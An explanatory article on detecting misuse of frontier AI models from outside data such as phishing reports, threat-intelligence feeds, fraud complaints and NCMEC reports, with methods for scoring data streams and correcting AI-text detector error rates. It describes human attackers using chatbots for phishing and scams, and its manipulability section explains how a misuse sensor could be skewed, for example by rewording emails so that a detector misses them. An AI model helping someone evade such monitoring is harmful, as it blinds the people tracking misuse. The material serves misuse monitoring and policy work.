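# Using spam, malware, fraud and other real-world data to detect misuse of frontier AI models

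## What outside data can show about misuse of advanced AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Misuse means the deliberate use of such a model by a person or group to cause harm, for example through fraud, intrusion or deception. The most direct evidence of misuse is in provider logs, which are the records that the companies running the models keep of what users asked and what the models did. Misuse also leaves traces in places the companies do not control, such as spam folders, phishing reports, malware collections, bug bounty queues and fraud complaints. Outsiders can study some of those traces without a provider's permission, although most of the data were collected for other purposes, such as blocking an email or refunding a customer.

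### One phishing campaign and its traces

In late April 2025, bank analysts who covered Taiwan's semiconductor industry began receiving emails from a fictitious investment firm proposing a collaboration. A link led to a ZIP file containing a program that installed a simple backdoor, which let the attackers run commands on the victim's computer. *Phish and Chips*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, attributes the campaign to a China-aligned group that the company calls UNK_DropPitch, with espionage as the likely motive.

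In October, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reported that the company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with this group's. The users asked for short, formally polite emails from an academic, industry or conference persona, then for changes of tone and regional wording. They left in giveaways such as implausible contact details. At least one email address used to register an account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. This links the accounts to the campaign, but not any particular ChatGPT session to a particular email.

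Of these records, only the provider log contains the prompt and the draft. Proofpoint based its case on the finished message, the sender's address, the link and the malware, all of which it had at the mail filter.

A recipient who finds an email suspicious may report it. In the UK, anyone can do so by forwarding the email to a free public service. By November 2025, the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had counted more than 48 million reports, which led to the removal of 237,000 scams across 422,000 web addresses, or about one scam removed for every 200 reports.

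Addresses of phishing sites also go into feeds that security firms and researchers use to block or study the sites. One widely used feed comes from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry consortium. According to *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), it supplies only metadata, such as the web address and the brand that the site imitates. It does not include the wording of the email, where one would look for signs that a model wrote it.

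A fraud complaint normally requires that someone lose money and tell the authorities. The emails to the bank analysts would rarely lead to one, since spies want documents and access. Ordinary phishing does lead to losses. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed attacks on customers of one large financial company for a year and found that at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake pages later suffered a fraudulent transaction. It also notes that victims tend to under-report. Annual statistics count each complaint only as one unit in a category, and even the totals can be hard to compare over time. The APWG has published phishing volumes since 2004, but according to the same paper, changes in its methods and sources rule out long-term analysis.

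### Sensors and the four tests

A data stream is a regularly updated record of events, such as the UK's email reports. It becomes a sensor when someone adds a rule that turns it into a measure of AI misuse, such as "the monthly share of reported emails that a classifier labels as machine-written". The sensor's usefulness depends as much on the rule as on the stream. Four tests help to judge the sensor, and the next section gives a method for scoring streams against them.

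Latency is the time from a harmful event to the moment a decision-maker can see it in the data. Oest and colleagues found that phishing attacks lasted 21 hours on average from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing bodies detected the attack nine hours in, and browser warnings peaked seven hours after that. Lee and colleagues tracked 286,237 addresses from the APWG feed and found that half the sites were gone within 5.46 hours of detection. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, caught 18.4% of them, after 4.5 days on average. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared blocklists and found that the median delay behind the APWG was 64 days for one list and 931 days for another.

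Evidence about AI can take even longer to emerge. *China-Linked Hackers Target Taiwan’s Chip Industry With Increasing Attacks* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Proofpoint's findings on the April emails became public on 16 July. OpenAI's disclosure came more than five months after the first emails.

Noise is variation in a data stream caused by anything other than the misuse being measured, including classification errors. For example, the UK service's running totals had reached 55.7 million reports and 250,000 scams removed by June 2026, according to Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026). Between November and June, reports arrived faster than their average pace since the service began in 2020, while removals were slower than theirs. An analyst could therefore conclude that phishing was accelerating or easing, depending on which measure they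 used. The gap could have causes unrelated to AI, such as publicity for the service, duplicate reports or slower removal work.

Access covers who may see the data, in what detail, how soon and on what terms. In the chain above, the public can read the totals, while mail companies keep the emails and the provider keeps the prompts. Oest and colleagues could link phishing visits to losses only because the targeted company worked with them, and they still did not disclose the number of fraudulent transactions.

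Manipulability is how easily someone could change what a sensor shows by creating, hiding or relabelling records. Reporting an email to the UK service takes about a minute, so a determined group could inflate the count. Most modern phishing sites already hide using what Oest and colleagues call cloaking, which means they show harmless content to any visitor that looks like a security company's crawler.

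### Why provider logs are not enough

Outside data is less precise than AI companies' detailed logs, but it is useful partly because companies mostly choose what to publish about misuse and when. The law requires them to report only some incidents. Compulsory statistics would not entirely solve this problem. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) warn in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that requiring companies to report declined requests and closed accounts may give them a reason to detect less misuse.

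A provider also sees only its own service. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Chinese attackers had used its coding tool against some 30 companies and government agencies. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, point out that the company caught the operation only because it ran on Anthropic's own platform. Nobody holds equivalent logs for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Attackers also use more than one model, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The users behind the phishing accounts looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or which model they used.

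The harm itself mostly happens off the platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars, but it could not verify those losses and does not know the total. A victim's bank would have a record of the payment but not of the scammers' prompts.

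Of the 480 AI incidents in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), external parties detected 456 and internal monitoring detected 24. These counts are a rough guide to how much outsiders contribute. They cover AI incidents of all kinds, not only misuse, and they probably overstate outsiders' share, because a problem that a company catches and fixes quietly may never be recorded.

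Tests before release measure what a model can do under chosen conditions. They can't show how many people will use it for harm, with which other tools or against whom, because that depends on events after release. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) argues that many uses cannot be foreseen at all, such as those in which two AI systems interact. The phishing case suggests that tests can also miss harm done with ordinary abilities. No ordinary test would count writing polite emails in good Japanese as a dangerous capability, and OpenAI found that its model had given the group no novel offensive ability, only incremental efficiency. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, also analyses anonymised, openly available usage data for signs of criminal misuse (AISI, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*).

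### The proposal to link the data

Stein and colleagues made an early and fairly complete case for combining data on how models are used with data on the harm they do. They divide the information governments might collect after a model's release into three kinds. Integration and usage information, held mostly by the companies that host models, shows which sectors and regions use them and how much. Application usage information shows what people do with a product, through activity logs or chats that users agree to share. Incident and impact information covers harms, near misses and wider social effects.

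They want monitoring to be "interconnected", meaning that analysts should link these kinds of data to trace a harm back to a use, and should also link the data to a response. They base this partly on the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines population-level monitoring of drugs with individual doctors' observations and can then add a warning to a drug or withdraw it.

The scheme works better for accidents and side effects than for crime, because fraudsters will not volunteer their chats. According to the paper itself, people's awareness that they are sharing data biases the sample, and usage data would be hard to collect at scale if many small actors ran open-weight models on their own hardware. Two years later, the link between usage data and impacts is still mostly missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists drawing meaningful insight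 about impacts from usage data among the key open challenges.

### Which sources will last

A detection system built on today's data sources may lose them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* (Wehner, 2026) examines six sources of intelligence on AI in cyberattacks, including what each one reveals, who controls it and whether it will last as models improve.

| Source | What it can show | Who holds it | What may weaken it |
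|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | How well models perform attack tasks in controlled tests | Governments, AI companies, evaluators; many results are public | Models master new tests soon after release |
| Defensive use on real systems | Whether AI finds and exploits real weaknesses | Security firms, AI companies, network defenders | Commercial interests shape what they publish |
| Open-source attack-testing tools | A minimum for what attackers can do | Anyone | Makers may stop releasing tools; models may write their own |
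| Underground forums | What criminals buy, sell and discuss | Those who monitor the forums | Talk may move to private channels |
| Incident forensics | Whether AI played a part in a given attack | The victim and perhaps a response firm | Attackers and models may leave fewer or false clues |
| Provider logs | What users asked a model to do | AI companies | Attackers may move to open-weight models or split work across providers |

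Wehner is fairly optimistic about keeping a rough overview of what AI can do, provided that researchers keep building harder and more realistic tests, but less optimistic about finding evidence of real attacks, especially the most advanced ones. Logs are the clearest source of this evidence, but Wehner expects attackers to leave hosted models if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or if most attacks turn out not to need a frontier model. Investigators would then have to rely more on forensics, just as models get better at hiding traces of attacks. Forensic evidence is already limited, since only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement, according to a US Justice Department figure that Wehner cites.

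This is a judgement about incentives, and the essay does not measure how many attackers have already moved. The phishing group is mixed evidence for it. The group's emails and routine code hardly needed a frontier model, yet its members used ChatGPT anyway, under an email address that reportedly also sent the phishing emails. Wehner's list leaves out the bulk streams, such as user reports and fraud complaints. If attackers shift to open-weight models, these should remain more useful than logs, because a victim can report a loss whatever software the thief used, but they will not readily show whether AI was involved.

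### Three questions a stream may answer

A data stream might help to show that criminals are using AI, that harm is rising because of it, or that a particular model is responsible. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as if it supported a stronger one.

To judge whether AI was used, analysts search the record for an AI marker, a feature of a text, file or report that they take as evidence of AI use. The security firm Volexity, which tracks an overlapping phishing group as UTA0388, had both the emails and the malware, and noticed invented personas and incoherent messages. Even so, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Volexity had only "medium confidence" that automation, "LLM or otherwise", had generated and sent some of the emails with little human oversight. The operators were careless, and OpenAI had confirmed that same week that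 they used ChatGPT.

Showing that harm is rising because of AI requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Proofpoint had observed only sporadic attacks on the semiconductor sector before March 2025, but several China-aligned groups then targeted the sector within months. Proofpoint points to export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, which would explain the increase without AI. Automation does not prove AI use either, because hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day are normal, as MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) notes. These include copies of the WannaCry worm, which still spread although its ransomware no longer works. If AI mainly makes existing methods faster, as CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues, its effect will look like an increase in ordinary attacks. Failed attacks add to the difficulty because they go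 unreported, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) observes.

Showing that a model was responsible for harm takes more evidence than showing that it was involved. OpenAI could identify from its logs which model the phishing group had used without knowing whether anyone was harmed. To hold that model responsible for a rise in phishing, an analyst would need to show that phishing rose, that AI caused the rise, and that the attackers could not have done as well with another model. Another model would very likely have worked as well for drafting emails and debugging simple code. Whether to pause one model's release depends on this last comparison, because a pause will prevent little misuse if users can switch to another model.

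## Defining what to measure and scoring a data stream

The first step in building a sensor is to write a question so precise that two analysts would count the same records. "Is AI making phishing worse?" is too vague because it does not specify whose email, which messages or what period. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, offers a method for writing precise questions and rules for judging the answers when the data are poor. It starts from the problem that a raw incident count can rise because people report more incidents, because more people use AI systems, or because each use does more harm. Analysts cannot separate these causes using the total alone.

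### Writing a countable question

Their template has four parts, abbreviated SORT: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe (the period in which to count it). Together they form the question "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

One of their examples is the number of self-driving car incidents involving injury or property damage each year per million miles driven on US public roads. Companies reported 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

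For this reason the method requires separate estimates of harm and of exposure, meaning the amount of use or opportunity against which an analyst counts harm. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers of evidence:

- **Tier 1** is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports that US regulators require.
- **Tier 2** combines partial sources and proxies. Databases of news reports can supply a minimum here, since the true harm cannot be smaller than the harm on record.
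- **Tier 3** is a plausible range from experts, for cases where no public figures support even a rough estimate.
- **Tier 4** is abstention. It applies when the experts cannot agree or when their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it identifies data that still needs collecting. If the analyst doesn't abstain, they compare two periods and assign the result to one of four trajectories.

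| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current strategy | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

These labels describe only direction, so total harm can grow under "mitigating" if exposure rises faster than the harm per exposure falls. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value very probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A simulation then draws many possible values and calculates how often each trajectory occurs. The remaining probability is assigned to "unclassifiable".

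### How weak counts can mislead

The paper's main case study concerns the number of US conversations about suicide or self-harm each year in which an AI system encourages it or fails to discourage it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six described individual people, while three were safety tests and three were general stories about many users. Two of the general stories pushed the estimated harm count for 2025 above 10,000. A similar monitor run by the OECD had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories left one for 2024 and three for 2025.

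The researchers therefore built Tier 2 estimates from user numbers and from OpenAI's figures on how often such conversations occur and how its models respond. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, and exposure rose from 4 million to 12 million. The simulation results were 58.6% "mitigating", 31.6% "unclassifiable" and 9.8% "escalating".

Even this result rests on less evidence than the number of sources suggests. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's rate of undesired responses, so the user numbers largely cancel out when the analyst divides harm by exposure. The fall in the harm rate from 60% to about 33% therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's evaluation of its own models, which the researchers applied to every chatbot.

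Deliberate harm is even harder to measure, because attackers do not report how often they try. For AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, the researchers used Verizon's annual breach data, in which recorded breaches at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They also had no count of attempted attacks, so they abstained. They abstained on deepfake investment scams too. They could have used the number of Americans online as the exposure for the scams, but that number has barely changed since 2023 and does not measure how many scams people see.

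### A question for AI-written phishing

Email is a more promising case, since mail companies can count the messages they deliver. A question of the same form might read:

> How many phishing emails written mostly by an AI model reach the inbox each calendar month, per million emails delivered to UK business mailboxes hosted by one mail provider?

This wording prevents several disputes about the measurement. Using one provider keeps coverage fairly steady. "Mostly" excludes a message that a scammer wrote and only had corrected for spelling. "Reach the inbox" excludes blocked messages, so a better filter would lower the count even if criminals sent more. A study of the criminals' behaviour should count blocked messages too.

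The question also counts every delivered copy, which measures what recipients face but lets one huge campaign dominate a month. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for the image-sharing platform Pinterest. It measures the share of views that go to prohibited content, because a post may get millions of views or none. This share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so phishing reports may be a poor substitute for a sample of delivered mail.

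Even a completely accurate answer would measure only the use of AI, so the analyst also needs the total number of phishing emails to see whether phishing itself is growing.

### A scoring scale

Once the question is settled, an analyst can grade a data stream from 0 to 3 on each of the four tests. The cut-offs below are conventions, and a decision due within days would need stricter latency cut-offs.

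| Grade | Latency, from event to publication | Noise: wrong labels, uneven coverage, changes in collection | Access | Cost of moving the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Days | All three measured or ruled out | Anyone can read individual records | Requires control of the organisation that keeps the records |
| 2 | Weeks | Two of the three | Individual records under contract or after vetting | Months of work or a large budget |
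| 1 | Months | One of the three | Totals only | Days of work or a modest budget |
| 0 | Over a year, or unknown | None | Sealed | Hours of work by one person |

The lowest grade is more informative than the total, because it shows where the sensor is most likely to fail. Adding up the grades would be a mistake, since a fast public feed would get a respectable total even if meaningless labels made it useless.

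### Latency: finding the slowest step

Public health agencies have long had to work out where a warning gets held up. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, divided the time from exposure to intervention into a series of milestones, so that evaluators could compare systems stage by stage. For AI misuse, four steps are enough:

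1. From the event to its discovery
2. From discovery to a report
3. From the report to a record in the database
4. From the record to publication

Publication, the last step, can be the slowest. The FBI receives online fraud complaints throughout the year but publishes the figures annually. KTVU reported the 2025 figures on 7 April 2026 in *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A complaint made in early January 2025 would have taken 15 months to appear in them. If complaints arrived evenly through the year, the average wait was about nine months. Monthly publication would remove most of that delay, even if nobody detected fraud any faster.

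Feeds of technical indicators, such as malicious web addresses and file fingerprints, often update within hours, so most of their delay comes before an indicator is added. *TIBlender* (2026) compared indicators collected from social media with six public feeds and found 1,126 in both, of which 18.7% had appeared on social media first. Paid feeds can also be slow. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial providers and found that the few indicators listed by both appeared in one feed a month, on average, before the other.

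These comparisons omit the delay between the start of an attack and its first appearance in any feed. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, defines latency as the time since an indicator first appeared in any feed, so the first feed to list it has zero latency even if the attack had been running for months. To measure the full delay, an analyst needs the date of the event itself, for example from a victim's records.

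### Noise: labels, coverage and collection

Reports of child sexual abuse material show how badly a label can mislead. US companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) on a form with a single tick-box marked "Generative AI". NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025, and news coverage described a flood of AI-made images. As Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, 380,000 of the 485,000 came from Amazon, which later said that none of them concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned its AI training data for known images and reported apparent matches, using a threshold it knew would produce many false positives. The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until Bloomberg investigated.

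NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a total of 1.5 million reports for 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained no usable information. The remaining 400,000 or so are still about six times the 2024 total. Only some 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and another 133,000 did not explain how AI was involved, so the total number of reports overstated AI-made material. Companies' labels on individual files understated it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, but the companies had marked only about 11,000.

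A stream has uneven coverage when it picks up some kinds of event far more often than others. Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and found that most hardly overlapped. Over the same period, one feed of machines that scan the internet for weaknesses listed 361,004 addresses and another listed 1,572. Bouwman and colleagues found an average overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0% between two commercial providers, even for the 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track.

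*Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* notes that a system that misses many cases can still track trends if the proportion it catches stays reasonably constant. That condition is hard to meet. In Mengesha and colleagues' account, a case enters an incident database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and it is then picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If, for illustration, each of these six steps let through half of the cases, the database would hold under 2% of them. A rise from 50% to 60% at one step would then increase the count by a fifth with no change in harm.

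Changes in collection often cause such shifts. German and colleagues warn of "pseudo-outbreaks", which are apparent epidemics produced by the surveillance system. They say that greater awareness, new diagnostic tests and new methods, among other things, can change how many cases a system catches. The FBI's 2025 report was the first in its 25 years with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The report counted 22,364 AI-related complaints. That number can serve as a baseline, but it cannot show a rise because there is no comparable figure for 2024. An analyst should keep a dated list of every change to a form, category, filter or group of contributors, and check it before explaining any jump.

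### Access: who can check the records

A public feed of individual records scores highest, because anyone can rerun the sensor's rule on them and look for mistakes. Records available under a contract or after vetting score second. Li and colleagues obtained some of their data this way, sometimes by promising not to name the supplier. Published totals score third, although anyone can see them, because nobody can reclassify the underlying cases. Sealed records, such as most provider logs, score lowest.

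Access also determines whether outsiders can check the other three grades. Anyone able to read a sample of Amazon's reports could have seen that they lacked basic details. Even NCMEC could not have fixed the label, because the reports contained neither the files nor their digital fingerprints.

A stream can also be partly public. Pinterest publishes its method and the relative changes in prohibited content but keeps the actual levels confidential. Outsiders can therefore judge how well the system detects change without knowing how much prohibited content there is.

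### Manipulability: the price of a false signal

Public health guidance is less useful for this test. German and colleagues list nine attributes of a good surveillance system, including timeliness, sensitivity and stability but not resistance to deliberate tampering. The six measures that Li and colleagues propose for security feeds also omit it, although attackers have an obvious interest in what those feeds contain.

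A practical approach is to work out how many records someone would have to change to produce a misleading result, and what that would cost. In a hypothetical stream of 10,000 reported emails a month, a detector flags 1,000 (10%) as AI-written.

| Aim | Method | Emails needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the share to 12% | Add AI-written emails | About 230 |
| Lower it to 8% | Keep flagged emails out of the stream | About 220 |
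| Lower it to 8% | Reword emails so that the detector misses them | 200 |
| Lower it to 8% | Add human-written emails | 2,500 |

The numbers in the first three rows are similar, but the effort required is not. At a minute per report, one person could add 230 emails in under four hours. Keeping emails out of the stream is difficult because it means stopping recipients from reporting them. Rewording could be the easiest, because a criminal can change how a whole campaign is labeled by editing one template. This sensor would score 0. Limiting reports per person and removing duplicates would make adding emails harder but would do little about rewording. The estimate also has to account for the motive to manipulate the number, which grows once a release decision depends on it.

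Amazon changed NCMEC's count unintentionally. A contributor that supplies 78% of a stream's records can easily distort it by accident, so an analyst should always recalculate the measure without the largest contributor. As a measure of AI-made abuse material, NCMEC's yearly total would score 1 for latency, 0 for noise, 1 for access and at most 1 for manipulability. It would better measure NCMEC's workload, since even a mislabelled report takes up staff time.

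### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Some wrong labels are correctable. A detector of AI-written text makes two kinds of error, and an analyst who knows how often each occurs can estimate the true share of AI-written emails from the share that the detector flags. The true positive rate is the proportion of AI-written emails that it flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of human-written emails that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is therefore:

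flagged share = (true positive rate × true share) + (false positive rate × (1 − true share))

Rearranging gives the correction:

**true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)**

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on disease screening, corrects the flagged share for the detector's error rates. In an invented example, a detector flags 30% of phishing emails as AI-written, with a false positive rate of 2% and a true positive rate of 80%. The true share is (30 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 36%. If the false positive rate is really 10%, the same 30% implies a true share of (30 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 29%. An unnoticed change in the error rate could also create a false trend. With the true share fixed at 36%, a rise in the false positive rate from 2% to 10% would lift the flagged share from 30% to about 35%.

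The problem is worse when AI-written emails are rare, which is when an early warning would be most valuable. Suppose the detector flags 2.5% of emails and the true positive rate is still 80%.

| Flagged share | False positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

An error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. A change in the false positive rate can also hide growth. If the true share doubled from 0.6% to 1.3%, the flagged share should rise from 2.5% to about 3%. But if the false positive rate fell from 2% to 1.5% at the same time, the flagged share would stay at 2.5% and the analyst would miss the increase.

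Measuring the false positive rate precisely takes a large sample. By the standard formula, if the detector were tested on 1,000 emails known to be human-written, a 2% estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about 3,000 emails, and narrowing it to a tenth of a point takes about 75,000.

Texts written before ChatGPT's release are one source of such samples. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on admissions essays from that period and found very low false positive rates. For one detector, the rate rose about tenfold when the researchers lowered the confidence threshold and counted "mixed" texts as AI-written. They could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they did not know which applicants had used AI. Phishing analysts have the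 same problem. Also, emails from before ChatGPT may not resemble what people write without AI today.

The false positive rate also depends on what counts as AI-written. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), researchers had a model make extremely minor edits to human texts, and three commercial detectors flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of the edited texts. These flags are false positives if the goal is to count emails written mostly by AI, but they are correct if the goal is to count any use of AI.

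The formula becomes unstable when the true and false positive rates are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by about 1.3 points when the rates are 80% and 2%, but by ten points when they are 12% and 2%. The estimate can also be negative when the flagged share is below the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in a study of peer review, set negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for a single estimate, but a monthly sensor should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros biases the average upwards and can hide the start of a rise.

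As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest apply the correction only once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the invented example, a 2% rate needs no correction when the detector flags 30% of emails, but it is well over the threshold when the detector flags 2.5%. They also distrust sudden increases, because false positives inflate the measured level of a rare event. When an alert fires, they label the same sample again and have experts check the items that most influence the result before accepting the increase as real.

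## Measuring AI use in spam and phishing

Email is where researchers have come closest to measuring criminal use of AI directly, because mail companies hold the text of malicious messages and years of older text to compare it with. But published estimates of the AI-made share range from under 5% to over 80% for overlapping periods. Much of that gap comes from differences in what each company counted. Spam (unsolicited bulk mail) and phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted party to steal passwords, data or money) also reach analysts by different routes, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

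### The Columbia, Chicago and Barracuda study

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025) gives the most careful estimate so far. Hao, Tran and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks used hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

Nobody can know for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email, so the researchers assumed that people had written virtually all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They ran three detectors of AI-written text on those emails to measure how often each one wrongly flagged human writing. They also generated a varied set of emails with language models to measure how many each detector caught. Then they ran the detectors on emails sent after the release.

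All three indicated a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise of them, the researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI had generated at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or colleague to obtain a payment. They published no separate estimate for ordinary phishing emails that link to fake login pages.

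The words "at least" reflect the choice of detector. A detector that rarely flags human-written text usually misses some AI-written text, so the share it flags is a minimum as long as false positives stay rare. Barracuda's summary of the work, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, mentions the false positive baseline but doesn't give the number.

The researchers also found that the emails flagged as AI-generated were more formal than the rest, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but conveyed about the same urgency. Some were reworded versions of one message, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters or attracted more clicks. Hao told Columbia's news service that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia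 Engineering Research Finds*).

If attackers mostly use AI to polish their own drafts, some of the 51% may be messages that people wrote and a model only corrected. The figure is therefore better evidence that spammers now routinely use AI than that models write half of all spam.

The figure is also a share of the mail that one company caught, sent mostly to people in countries where English is widely spoken. Barracuda's summary generalizes beyond that sample, concluding that a model probably wrote most of the mail in the average junk folder. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, applied the figure to "all malicious and spam emails", although the study put the AI-generated share of business email compromise (BEC) at 14%.

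None of this measures harm. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested 7,700 people and found that emails tailored to each recipient with a model's help had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing emails. The advantage was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic emails. If criminals replaced human-written generic emails with AI-written ones, the AI share could therefore rise a great deal with very few additional victims. A small shift towards personalised emails could add many victims while barely changing the AI share. Research presented in mid-2026 found limited gains for criminals. Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh (2026) said criminals were experimenting with AI tools but, as far as his team could tell, were getting no real benefits from them in their own work.

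### Why the calibration weakens with time

The method depends on text written before ChatGPT's release, which makes up at most ten months of the Barracuda corpus. Those months show how often the detectors mistook human-written spam for AI-generated spam in 2022, but an analyst in late 2026 needs to know how often they do so now.

People's writing has changed since then. Many now read AI-written text every day, borrow its phrases and accept corrections suggested by AI. A scammer may also copy the wording of a genuine company email that a model helped to write. This makes human-written emails resemble AI-written ones more closely and raises the false positive rate.

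A higher false positive rate lowers the corrected estimate for BEC much more than the one for spam. The table below corrects the flagged shares, 51% for spam and 14% for BEC, for detector errors, using the illustrative assumption that the detector catches 80% of AI-written emails.

| Current false positive rate | Implied AI share of spam | Implied AI share of BEC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 16% |
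| 5% | 61% | 12% |
| 10% | 59% | 6% |

The conclusion that AI is common in spam would hold even if the error were large. For business email compromise (BEC), however, if the false positive rate rose from 1% to 10% without the analyst noticing, the true AI share would be about a third of the analyst's estimate.

Models have also changed, which pushes the error the other way. The researchers tested their detectors on emails from AI models available at the time. Newer models may write more naturally, and an attacker can ask for a casual tone or a few mistakes. Suppose AI still writes 63% of spam, but the detector catches 40% of those emails instead of 80%. The flagged share of spam would drop from 51% to about 26%, and spammers would seem to be abandoning AI. If human and AI writing became indistinguishable, the detector would flag both at the same rate and its output would carry no information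 about authorship.

Agreement among the three detectors gives some protection against the quirks of any one of them. A general change in how people write could still raise all three results together, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole rise in the share of spam flagged as AI-written. If none of the spam were AI-written, the detector would have to flag about half of the human-written messages to produce a figure of 51%.

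The estimate also stops in April 2025. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) draws on 3.1 billion emails from January 2026, a third of which were malicious or unwanted, so the company has plenty of data to extend the estimate. An extension would need a new test of the false positive rate, for example on emails that people are paid to write under supervision without AI.

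### Hoxhunt's December jump

Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, studies a different set of emails, the suspicious messages that its more than 4 million users report after those messages have passed their employers' filters. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) says that AI-generated attacks made up less than 5% of the total in each of the first 11 months of 2025. The share rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026.

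Hoxhunt's analysts looked for signs of AI in emails and on the web pages they linked to. One sign was comments such as "Main Content" or "Click to Call" in the HTML, the code that controls a message's layout. Recipients don't see these comments, but language models often add them when they generate a page. Other signs included highlighted boxes with a thick left border, rounded buttons, emojis beside the main instruction, and polished, formal grammar.

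These features suggest AI use, but each has other explanations. Human web designers also comment their code, and rounded buttons are common in legitimate marketing. Several features together are stronger evidence than any one alone. Baker and Cartier describe the aim as finding emails that were "possibly executed via generative AI", which is more cautious than the report's headline of a "14x" surge in AI-generated attacks.

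That multiple is the December share divided by the November share, so the number of AI-made emails would have grown 14-fold only if the total number of reported emails had stayed the same. According to the report's summary, the trend "held steady into 2026", but the share fell by 16 percentage points in January.

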